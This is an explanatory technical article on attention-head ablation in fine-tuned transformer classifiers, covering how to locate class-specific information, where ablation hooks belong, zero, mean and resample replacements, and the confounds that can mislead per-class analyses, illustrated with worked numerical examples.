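# Attention-head ablation for locating class-specific information in fine-tuned transformers, and its confounds

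## Attention heads, fine-tuned classifiers and what removing a head can test

Attention-head ablation is a method for studying transformers, the family of neural networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers. A researcher replaces the output of one small component of a trained network, an attention head, during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to prediction). The weights stay the same, with no retraining, and the researcher records which predictions change on the same inputs. When the network is a classifier, the researcher can count these changes separately for each class. Finding that a head's removal hurts one class and spares the others does not by itself show that information about that class is located in that head, for reasons that depend on how a head's output reaches the prediction.

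### From a text to class scores

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and treated each patch as a token. The network then holds one vector per position in the sequence, and each layer adds two updates to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. One update comes from the layer's attention heads, which mix information from different positions, and the other from a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attention is therefore the only way the word "telescope" in the middle of a text can affect the vector at the start of it.

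A classifier needs one answer for the whole text, so it has to read that answer off somewhere. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented an encoder, a transformer in which every position can draw on every other. They placed a special token, [CLS], in front of each input and fed the classifier only the final vector at that position. The image model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has a learnable class token that does the same job. If $x_{\text{CLS}}$ is this final vector and $w_c$ a learned vector for class $c$, the score (logit) of the class is

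$$s_c = w_c^\top x_{\text{CLS}},$$

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. This read-out is narrow. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), other positions and intermediate layers hold useful information that the final [CLS] vector discards.

Such classifiers are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled text, mostly by predicting hidden words; BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues on labelled examples. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* how an output layer with one unit per label replaces the one that covered the whole vocabulary, and how the resulting model is substantially more accurate than the same architecture trained on the labels from random initial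 weights.

For four classes, the new classification layer adds only $4 \times 768 = 3{,}072$ weights to the roughly 110 million in BERT-base. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights too, but starts from their pre-trained values, so a head that matters for one class may well have had a function before the model saw any labels. Devlin and colleagues warn, however, that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learns to gather topical evidence at that position largely from the labelled data.

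### What one head adds

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and its heads. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters the attention layer. Head $h$ has three learned matrices, $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$, and computes

$$A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)^\top (W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j .$$

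The left-hand formula compares position $i$ with every position $j$, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. Row $i$ of the matrix $A^h$, called a query row, contains the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. The head output $z^h_i$ is the average of the positions' value vectors under these weights. The smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers, so each head output has only $d_k = 768/12 = 64$ numbers.

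A matrix $W_O$, the output projection, turns the joined head outputs into one update $a_i$ to the residual stream:

$$a_i = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1_i \\ \vdots \\ z^H_i \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, z^h_i .$$

Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the head outputs and multiplied the result by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues split $W_O$ into one block of columns per head and summed the heads' separate contributions. The two forms are equivalent, but the sum makes the effect of removing a head easier to see. Replacing $z^h_i$ with another vector $r$, in the simplest case zeros, changes the layer's update by exactly $W_O^h(r - z^h_i)$. The outputs of the other heads in that layer stay the same because their inputs have not changed.

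The heads' outputs combine by simple addition only within the layer's update. Transformers also rescale the stream through layer normalisation, after each addition in the design of Vaswani and colleagues and before each block in that of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Removing one term therefore changes the scale of all the others, and every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output. A change in the final prediction combines the loss of the head's own contribution to the class score with the effects of this rescaling and of the changes in later layers.

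### Why people remove heads, and why class by class

Ablation is older than transformers. Neuroscientists damage brain tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer, and Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to image classifiers in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. In transformers, interest in ablation grew out of a dispute about attention weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early studies took these weights as explanations of a prediction, until others showed that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Researchers turned to removing heads for causal evidence. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that most heads could be removed individually without much loss, and that a fine-tuned BERT could lose up to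 40% of its heads together before accuracy suffered noticeably. Voita and colleagues removed heads from translation models in the same year, and pruning (shrinking a model by deleting what it does not need) was an early motive. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) tested the 144 heads of an image encoder and found some whose individual removal improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2%. Measuring the effect of removal on each class serves other purposes. Someone debugging a classifier wants to know which parts lie behind one kind of error, or whether a class rests on an irrelevant cue such as a news agency's signature line. *Chop Chop BERT* (2021) includes an early table of this sort, which gives the change in accuracy on each type of question when one head is removed from a model that answers questions about pictures.

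Accuracy averaged over all classes can also hide the effect of an ablation almost entirely. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a convolutional network, an older design without attention, that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they switched off one unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms.

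Zhou and colleagues then interpreted a curve of such drops as a measure of "the degree of class-specific information carried by individual units". This interpretation, which could easily be applied to attention heads too, conflates claims that can be true or false independently.

### Four claims

1. Effect: removing the head changes the model's predictions.
2. Selectivity: removing the head changes predictions for one class more than for the others.
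3. Information: the head output differs between classes, so that someone who saw only this vector could guess the class better than chance.
4. Use: the model relies on that information when it predicts the class.

The usual evidence is a class drop. Class recall is the share of a class's test examples that the model labels correctly, and the class drop is the intact model's recall minus its recall with the head removed. A non-zero class drop is enough to establish the effect claim. A trained classifier gives the same scores for the same text every time, so if forty texts change label when only one head is altered, the alteration caused the changes. This conclusion is certain, but only for those texts and that replacement value.

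An uneven loss across classes can have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the removed component is selective for the class that suffers most. Meyes and colleagues removed single units from a small network that reads handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest loss on the digit 1. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, report a case with attention heads that is harder to interpret. They studied a 12-layer classifier that labels prompts either as benign or as injections, which are hostile instructions meant to hijack a language model. They scored each head by how strongly it pushed towards a label and how much it contributed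 to the residual stream, then removed the six heads that dominated correct *benign* decisions. The classifier lost 138 correctly detected injections and only 9 correctly labelled benign prompts, although the test set held twice as many benign prompts as injections. When they removed the six heads that dominated correct injection decisions, the classifier lost 257 correctly detected injections and gained 50 correctly labelled benign prompts.

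In all six ablations that Bouger and colleagues tabulate, injections account for nearly all of the drop in performance, whichever class was used to choose the heads. Someone looking only at these drops would call both sets "injection heads". Removing these heads may simply bias the classifier towards "benign". The study compares only three ways of ranking heads, so we can't tell from it whether removing six random heads would have the same effect.

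Even if a selective drop in accuracy passes every check, it does not establish that the removed head carried information about the class. Suppose a head adds the same vector at the [CLS] position for every text, and this vector ends up raising the score for one class by 0.8. Without the head, the model misclassifies every text of that class that it had classified correctly by a margin of less than 0.8. The drop falls on one class, even though the head's output is identical for all texts and so contains no information about their classes.

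Evidence that a head carries information comes from examining its output. In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (2025), a classifier trained on the outputs of the four heads in one layer of an image transformer showed that different heads favoured different labels, with one head specialising in 23 labels. Because no head was removed, the result doesn't show whether the model uses these differences.

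A head's output can carry information about the class without affecting the class scores. For example, if a classifier reads only from [CLS], whatever a last-layer head adds at other positions cannot reach the scores, because no attention follows. Showing that the model uses the information requires showing that the class-dependent part of the head's output reaches the scores and changes them. A drop in a class's recall after the head is removed does not establish this, even when the information is known to be in the head's output. That output may vary with the class in a direction that later layers ignore, while a constant part of it raises one class's score. Removing the head would then lower that class's recall by removing the constant part, even though the class information had no effect on the scores.

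The class drop alone supports the effect claim. It also supports the selectivity claim once the analyst has ruled out other causes of an uneven loss. The claims about information and use need different experiments.

### A constructed example

Consider a constructed case with made-up numbers. An encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all, has gone through fine-tuning to sort news texts into World, Sport, Business and Science. The test set holds 250 texts per class, none of them from the training data. An analyst removes one head at a time, putting zeros in place of its output at every position, and computes four class drops for each head. That makes 576 numbers. By far the largest belongs to head 4 of layer 9:

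| Class | Correct, intact model | Correct, head removed | Class recall | Class drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 230 | 228 | 92.0% → 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Sport | 244 | 244 | 97.6% → 97.6% | 0.0 |
| Business | 225 | 222 | 90.0% → 88.8% | 1.2 |
| Science | 220 | 178 | 88.0% → 71.2% | 16.8 |

Removing head 4 of layer 9 lowers overall accuracy from 91.9% to 87.2%, and 42 of the 47 newly misclassified texts are Science texts. This result does not by itself show that the head holds the model's information about science news.

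The same table has other possible explanations. The zeros themselves may cause the harm, since later layers may never have received such an input in training and may respond in ways that reveal little about the head's normal contribution. A constant push towards Science, as described above, would also produce this pattern.

Science had the lowest recall before any head was removed, so many of its texts may be classified correctly by only a small margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others). If so, a disturbance that affected all four classes equally would still change the predictions for more Science texts than Sport texts. Head 4 might just add an unusually large vector, so that removing it does general damage that appears first in Science.

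The analyst reported the largest of 576 drops, and the largest of 576 noisy numbers will look impressive even when it is only noise. A loss of 42 texts in 250 is probably too large to come from the choice of test texts alone. It is much less certain that a second fine-tuning run from the same pre-trained weights would produce any head whose removal causes such a loss.

Conversely, a head may matter even if removing it causes no visible drop in performance. If two heads have the same function, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both appear unimportant. Later components may also change their output to make up part of what the ablation removed, an effect known as self-repair. Several of the other 143 heads could therefore matter for Science as much as head 4 does.

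Finally, the head may respond to something that merely accompanies science news in this collection, such as a university's name in the opening line or the layout of a press release. Its output would then carry information about the label, and the model might well use that information, but the classifier would fail on a science story written in any other style.

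## Choosing what to remove and where in the computation to remove it

The analyst in the news example replaced the output of head 4 of layer 9 with zeros at every position. This meant choosing both how much of the network to ablate and at which step of the computation to do it. Changing either choice can produce a different list of important heads from the same model and texts.

### Units of removal

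Most studies remove a single head at all positions at once. For BERT-base, which has 144 heads, this takes 144 runs over the test set, plus one with the intact model. One reason to remove heads in sets is that removing them one at a time misses heads that can substitute for each other. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 11 billion groups of six, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing sets. Bouger and colleagues took the top six heads of a ranking. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) grouped heads by the shape of their attention matrices, in a BERT-large model that answers questions about a passage. The model could not do the task after all "diagonal" heads, which attend mainly to nearby tokens, were removed, while removing all "vertical" heads, which attend to the same few tokens from every position, lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%.

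The heads of one layer are called a layer row because researchers usually draw heads as a grid with one row per layer. The output projection has a bias $b_O$, a learned constant vector that belongs to the whole layer rather than to any one head. Zeroing all twelve head outputs leaves $b_O$ in the layer's update, but skipping the attention layer removes it too, so these two ways of removing a layer row can give different class drops.

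Within a single head, "row" can also mean a position's query row of attention weights. Removing the query row of position $i$ replaces the head's output at that position only.

A column of the attention matrix contains the weights that all positions give to one token. Removing the column hides that token from the other positions. Suppose a query row gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst wants to hide the first. Setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The other two tokens then contribute half as much as they do under the first method, so the measured effect mixes the loss of one token with a weaker output overall.

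In the news example, an analyst could hide the university's name in the opening line from head 4 of layer 9 to see whether the head's effect on Science depends on the name. But earlier layers may have already copied the name's information to other positions, and by layer 9 the vector at the name's own position also contains information from the rest of the text. To keep the name's information from reaching any other position, the analyst would have to mask the name's column in every head from the first layer onwards.

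### Why only one query row counts in the last layer

In the last layer of a model that classifies from [CLS], no further attention can carry a head's output from other positions to the class scores. Most of the head's attention matrix therefore has no effect on the prediction. If $x_j$ are the vectors entering that layer's attention heads, the attention update at [CLS] is

$$a_{\text{CLS}} = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{\text{CLS},j}\,\bigl(W_V^h x_j + b_V^h\bigr),$$

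where $b_V^h$ is the head's value bias, a learned constant that the simpler formula above left out. The only attention weights in this expression are those of the [CLS] query row. For a text of 200 tokens, 200 of a head's 40,000 attention weights can affect the class scores. The other tokens still matter through their vectors $x_j$.

In the second-to-last layer, every query row can affect the classifier's output, because the last layer's heads use the updated vectors from all positions. Every query row in the last layer also affects the output if the classifier averages the final vectors of all positions.

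Averaging a last-layer head's attention over all its query rows therefore produces a picture made almost entirely of weights that cannot affect the prediction. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked at the [CLS] row alone in fine-tuned models and found that, for most of their tasks, the largest weight in the last layer went to [SEP], the token that marks the end of a sentence.

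In earlier layers, removing query rows separately helps show how a head's effect reaches the prediction. If removing only the [CLS] row of head 4 in layer 9 makes the model misclassify 35 more Science texts, while removing only the other rows adds 3 errors, then most of the head's effect comes from what it writes directly at [CLS]. These counts need not add up to the 42 errors added by removing the whole head, because the model may still classify some texts correctly after either removal alone but not after both.

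### Before or after the output projection

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that can change data as they pass a chosen point in the network. A hook placed just after the output projection instead of just before it does not remove a head.

Take a layer with two heads whose outputs are single numbers, $z = (3, 1)$, and a residual stream of two channels. With $z$ written as a row vector, each head has one row of $W_O$ (in the earlier formula, which used column vectors, each head had a block of columns):

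$$(3,\ 1)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 4 & -1\end{pmatrix} = 3\,(1,\ 2) + 1\,(4,\ -1) = (7,\ 5).$$

Removing head 1 means setting the 3 to zero, which leaves $(4, -1)$. A hook after the projection receives only the sum, $(7, 5)$. If it sets the first output channel to zero because that channel has the same index as the head, the result is $(0, 5)$. This removes both the 3 from head 1 and the 4 from head 2 in the first channel, and keeps the 6 that head 1 added to the second.

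A misplaced hook can lead an analyst to assign a head to the wrong class. Suppose class A's score is the first channel and class B's score is the second. Removing head 1 correctly lowers A's score by 3 and B's by 6, so the head contributes more to B. The misplaced hook lowers A's score by 7 and leaves B's unchanged, so the analyst would report head 1 as a head for class A.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured how much it changed the results in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each test sequence consisted of four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang made 200 sequences, used half to rank the heads and kept the other half for later checks. A head's effect was the average fall in the log-probability of the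 correct word after the head was removed. Huang measured it once with a hook on the input of the output projection and once with a hook on the attention block's finished output. Both hooks zeroed a slice of the same size, selected by the same head number.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the correct and misplaced hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again shared no head. The correlations are stronger evidence than the top fives that the misplaced hook's ranking had almost no relation to the correct one, because two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have completely different top fives about 84% of the time.

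Huang's two models belong to the same family and neither is a classifier, but the algebra applies equally to a fine-tuned encoder, where $W_O$ also mixes all heads into every output channel. In Hugging Face's widely used implementation of BERT, the attention block's final output also includes the addition to the residual stream and the layer normalisation. A hook there would delete part of what every earlier layer had added to the stream. The right place for the hook is the input of the linear layer that applies $W_O$.

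### Changing weights or attention patterns

Some studies leave the head outputs alone and change the head's weights or its attention matrix. Whether that amounts to removing the head depends on the biases and on the softmax. Because the weights in a query row sum to one, the head output is

$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j + b_V^h .$$

Setting the query, key and value matrices to zero removes the sum but leaves the value bias $b_V^h$. The head then adds the constant vector $W_O^h b_V^h$ at every position of every text. To make the head's output zero, the analyst has to set this bias to zero as well.

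Setting only the query and key matrices to zero instead makes the head's attention uniform, with weight $1/L$ on each token in a text of $L$ tokens. The score of token $j$ for position $i$ is proportional to $(W_Q^h x_i + b_Q^h)^\top (W_K^h x_j + b_K^h)$, so all tokens get the same score when $W_K^h = 0$. Setting only $W_Q^h$ to zero is not enough, because the term $b_Q^{h\top} W_K^h x_j$ still varies with token $j$.

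Under uniform attention, the head writes the average of all the value vectors in the text. For a topic classifier, this average may contain much of the evidence for the class, just as word counts would for a science story. Uniform attention therefore tests only whether the head's choice of tokens matters. Performance could stay the same under uniform attention even if the head is essential to one class.

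*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) changed one BERT layer at a time by setting its query and key matrices to zero and replacing its value matrices with the identity matrix. It then measured how well the layer's vectors predicted brain recordings. After the change, shallow layers predicted the recordings better for contexts of up to 25 words, while deep layers other than the output layer predicted them worse. Replacing the value matrices also changes what each head passes on, so one can't attribute these results to the attention pattern alone.

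"Setting attention to zero" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to the attention weights after the softmax or the scores before it. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to choose left or right from a written description of evidence, then removed each head by setting its attention weights to zero. Lin defines these weights as the softmax output, so the head's output becomes exactly zero. Zeroing the scores would have produced uniform attention instead.

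Masking all the scores in a query row causes further problems. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding −10,000 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, apart from rounding. Replacing every score with −10,000 gives uniform attention. Setting every score to minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero.

| Change | Head output afterwards | Effect on the layer's update |
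|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the head's slice before $W_O$ | 0 | Loses this head's contribution |
| Zeros in a slice after $W_O$ | Unchanged | Loses some channels of every head's contribution |
| Attention weights zero after the softmax | 0 | Loses this head's contribution |
| Query, key and value matrices zero, biases kept | $b_V^h$ | Keeps a constant vector from this head |
| Uniform attention | Average value vector of the text | Keeps the text's average content |
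| One token's scores at minus infinity before the softmax | Weighted average over the other tokens | Loses one token's direct contribution |

An ablation can replace a head's output with zero, a constant vector or the output's average over the text. This choice raises problems even when the hook is in the right place.

### When removing a head helps

Kovaleva and colleagues gave an early demonstration of head ablation in fine-tuned classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven language tasks and disabled one head at a time by making its attention uniform. They chose this method because it keeps information flowing through the head. On every task, disabling some heads raised the score. The best single-head gain ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 points on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task. On MRPC and on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence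 follows from another, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points.

They concluded that BERT has many more parameters than these tasks need. The size of the gains calls for some caution because RTE's public validation set has only 277 sentence pairs, so a gain of 3.2 points there would come from about nine of them. On QNLI and MNLI, which have far more data, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

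*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* reports similar gains for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but removes less than the word "ablation" suggests. Its procedure multiplies a head's attention to all image patches by 0.1 and rescales each query row to sum to one, which shifts weight to the class token. If the class token had weight $a$, its new weight is

$$a' = \frac{a}{a + 0.1\,(1-a)} .$$

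The patches keep 9% of the attention when $a = 0.5$ and 47% when $a = 0.1$, so at the lower value a head that drew mostly on the picture still draws heavily on it.

The study measured how often the right picture appeared among the first 1, 5 or 10 results for a caption, then averaged the three rates to get "mean recall", which differs from class recall. On a validation set, suppressing head 6 of layer 11 raised mean recall from 79.9 to 81.1. Suppressing all the heads whose individual suppression had helped raised it to 82.5, a gain of 2.6 points. On a separate test set, suppressing the same group of heads raised it by 1.5 points, from 81.1 to 82.6. The test gain suggests that some of these heads harm performance on this kind of data. Its smaller size is consistent with selection on the validation set having inflated the first gain.

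The benefit depended on the kind of image. With heads chosen by a search on 1,000 image–caption pairs from another collection, the rate at which the correct image ranked first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images in a further benchmark but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on its non-natural images.

If removing a head improves accuracy, the head may have been pushing predictions the wrong way on the test data, the value that replaces its output may supply something useful, or the improvement may be noise, selected as the best of many results. In a classifier, overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on one class falls. Suppose removing a head that favours Business corrects 12 World texts and spoils 5 Business texts. Overall accuracy on the 1,000 test texts rises by 0.7 points, although the head was helping the model to recognise Business. A head whose removal raises accuracy may therefore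 still contain information about a class, and the model may still use it.

### Keeping later attention patterns fixed

Removing a head changes the vectors that later layers receive, and with them the queries and keys that determine where later heads attend. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, separated this effect from the rest with pattern-preserving ablation. They ran each input through the intact model and recorded the attention matrices of all heads. In a second run, they removed the chosen head but made the other heads use their recorded matrices. If $x'_j$ are the altered vectors that reach a later head $g$, its output becomes

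$$z'^{\,g}_i = \sum_j A^g_{ij}\,\bigl(W_V^g x'_j + b_V^g\bigr),$$

with the old weights $A^g_{ij}$ and new values. The later head can pass on a changed signal, but it cannot shift its attention to other tokens.

Freezing the attention patterns during ablation prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, which is one possible form of self-repair. However, the result no longer describes how the model would behave without the head, since an ordinary forward pass would recompute the attention. Comparing ablation with frozen and recomputed attention shows how much of the drop in performance on a class depends on changed attention patterns. Aoyama and Wilcox found similar results with both, in language models whose outputs they compared with human reading times. This is some evidence that the choice matters little, but a fine-tuned classifier needs its own comparison. The two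 procedures give identical results for a head in the last layer, because no attention follows it.

### Head masks and tests of the hook

Many older ablation scripts use the head mask in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which multiplies each head's attention weights by a number. This requires "eager" attention, the plain implementation that calculates the weights as a separate step. Fused kernels, such as PyTorch's SDPA and FlashAttention, calculate scores, softmax and weighted average in one operation, so there is no intermediate matrix of weights to multiply.

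Hugging Face's Transformers library has reduced its support for the head mask over time. *Add support for sdpa (#28802)* documents that passing a head mask to a model with SDPA triggered a warning and a switch to eager attention. Later documentation for version 4 warned that the library ignored the mask unless the user had loaded the model with eager attention. Version 5, released in January 2026, removed both head masking and the function for pruning heads. The *Transformers v5 release notes* advise anyone who needs these features to stay on version 4.

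Current releases therefore do not apply a head mask, with or without fused kernels. According to the same release notes, all models now accept additional keyword arguments, so an old script that passes a head mask may well run without an error and return the intact model's predictions, in which case every class drop would be exactly zero.

A hook on the input of $W_O$ avoids the problem, because the head outputs exist at that point whichever kernel produced them. TransformerLens, a library for examining and changing a transformer's internal values, can run a model with hooks and gives access to $W_O$ separately for each head. Writing a custom attention function is riskier. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions (#45811)* explains that Hugging Face's library silently drops the attention mask if the user registers such a function without a matching mask function. In a text classifier,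 real tokens could then attend to the padding added to short texts in a batch.

A few tests on a handful of texts, with dropout switched off so that repeated runs agree, will expose most mistakes:

1. Attach the hook, remove it and run the model again. The class scores must match those of the intact model.
2. Compare the input of $W_O$ with and without the hook. Only the chosen head's slice may differ, and everything in earlier layers must stay the same.
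3. Replace the head output with an exact copy of itself. No score may change.
4. Replace the head output with a vector $r$. The layer's update, taken before its addition to the residual stream, must change by $W_O^h(r - z^h_i)$, apart from rounding. With zeros for every head in the layer, only $b_O$ may remain.
5. In the last layer of a model that classifies from [CLS], replace the head output at every other position. The scores must not change.

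Huang's code runs automatic versions of the first two tests before each experiment. It also shows that the misplaced hook changes the model's output while leaving the input of $W_O$ unchanged, so a change in predictions does not prove that the hook removed the intended head.

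## What to put in place of the removed output

In the news example, the analyst replaced the output of head 4 of layer 9 with zeros, and Science recall fell by 16.8 points. The same hook could have inserted any other vector of 64 numbers. The class drop depends on that vector, sometimes so strongly that a head looks vital under one replacement and irrelevant under another.

### A constant part and a varying part

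Suppose the analyst runs the intact model on a reference set of texts and records the head's output at one position, such as [CLS]. Let $\mu$ be the average of these outputs and $\delta(x)$ the difference between the output on text $x$ and that average:

$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this decomposition to compare zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation inserts $\mu$, so it removes only the part that varies with the text. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another, randomly chosen text $x'$, which keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth method, optimal ablation, which inserts the constant vector $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model.

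| Method | Inserted vector | Change to the layer's update |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $-W_O\,(\mu + \delta(x))$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $-W_O\,\delta(x)$ |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | $W_O\,(\delta(x') - \delta(x))$ |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | $W_O\,(a^* - \mu - \delta(x))$ |

The sizes of these changes follow from the fact that $\delta(x)$ averages to zero. Let $V$ be the average squared length of $W_O\,\delta(x)$. On texts like those in the reference set, the average squared length of the change is

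$$V \text{ (mean)}, \qquad V + \lVert W_O\,\mu \rVert^2 \text{ (zero)}, \qquad 2V \text{ (resample)}.$$

By this measure, the mean disturbs the layer's update less than any other constant vector. Resampling disturbs it twice as much as the mean does, because it removes the original text's variation and adds another text's. Zeroing disturbs the update most when the constant part is large. A small change to the update can still have a large effect on the class scores, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

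Zero ablation is equivalent to removing the head, and mean ablation is equivalent to removing it and adding a fixed bias vector to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). A head in BERT-base has $4 \times 768 \times 64 = 196{,}608$ weights, excluding biases. If mean ablation at every position leaves all predictions unchanged, one fixed vector per position can replace all those weights.

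### What zeros do to later layers

The later layers learned their weights with the constant part of the head's output always in the residual stream. Removing it can give those layers inputs they never received in training.

For example, a later feed-forward network might contain a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If the head's constant part contributes −4 to the unit's input and everything else contributes between 1 and 3, depending on the text, then the total in the intact model lies between −3 and −1, and the unit is off for every text. Zero ablation removes the −4, so the total lies between 1 and 3, and the unit is on for every text. It now adds a vector to the residual stream that it never added during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could not have made this vector harmless, because a unit that is always off gets no training signal. BERT's units switch on more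 gradually, but a large constant shift can push them out of their usual range too.

Layer normalisation spreads the disturbance further. Suppose the head's constant part has length 3 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 4. Their sum has length 5, which the normalisation rescales to a fixed value. Removing the constant part reduces the length to 4, so the normalisation makes the rest of the stream 25% larger than before.

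Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes the information about the text that the head's output carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the text like a different text, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and produce a state unlike any in training. A researcher who wants to know what the head contributed needs to measure the effect of deletion, but a drop in recall combines both effects. Huang, who used only zeros as replacements, lists this confound as a limitation and suggests mean or resample ablation as a check.

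Neither of these is free of spoofing. If a head writes a vector $v$ on half the texts and $-v$ on the other half, its mean is zero, a value it never takes. Resampling always inserts an output that the head really produced, but puts it in the wrong company. When the output comes from a Sport text and the other heads respond to a Science text, the later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred before. (Deliberately choosing a text from another class turns this into a test of what the head's output contains, which requires further controls.)

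### A constant offset that looks like class information

Take again a head that writes the same vector for every text, and suppose that this vector adds 1.5 to the Science score. In the intact model, the margins of Science texts follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The model labels a text correctly when its margin is positive, which gives a Science recall of

$$\Phi(2) = 97.7\%,$$

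where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zeroing the head lowers every Science margin by 1.5 and leaves a recall of

$$\Phi(2 - 1.5) = \Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%.$$

The class drop is 28.6 points, or about 71 of the 250 Science texts in the news example. No other class loses any recall, because lowering the Science score can only help texts from World, Sport and Business. A table of class drops would therefore make the head look perfectly selective for Science.

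Mean ablation inserts the same vector that the head would have written, so no score changes and the class drop is zero. Resampling gives the same result. Zeroing correctly shows that the model needs the offset, but adding 1.5 to the Science score of every text would repair the damage completely, without using any information about the text.

Real heads can come close to this. A last-layer head that attends mainly to [SEP] produces nearly the same output for every text if the vector at [SEP] varies little. This depends on the model, and recording the head's output on a few hundred texts is enough to check it.

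### How the reference set can decide which class suffers

Mean ablation has a weakness of its own, because the mean depends on which texts the analyst averages. Take a model with two classes, A and B, and a head that adds 2 to the A-minus-B score on A texts and subtracts 2 on B texts. The head helps both classes equally. If 90% of the reference texts belong to A, the mean contribution is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6 .$$

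An A text then receives 1.6 instead of 2, so its margin falls by 0.4. A B text receives 1.6 instead of −2, so its margin falls by 3.6. With a balanced reference set, the mean is 0 and both margins fall by 2. If a share $p$ of the reference texts are A texts, the margin falls by $4(1-p)$ for an A text and $4p$ for a B text. These two losses always add up to 4, and the reference set alone determines how they divide.

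If the margins in both classes again have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that the intact model has a recall of 97.7% on each, mean ablation gives these results:

| A texts in reference set | Mean contribution | Margin lost, A | Margin lost, B | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | −1.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 5.5% | 94.5% |

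An analyst would report a "B head" from the first row and an "A head" from the last, although the model is the same in both. Reference sets this skewed can easily arise, because many real collections contain far more texts of one class than of another and an analyst may average over the training data.

Resampling from the skewed set has the same bias. Nine times out of ten, an A text receives another A text's output and its margin doesn't change. Once in ten, it receives a B text's output and its margin drops by 4. The average drop is 0.4, as with the mean, but recall on A texts is 88.2% instead of 94.5%, because a drop of 4 overturns almost every prediction, whereas most margins are larger than 0.4. Recall on B texts falls to 11.8%. Mean and resample ablation can therefore give different recall even when they give the same average margin.

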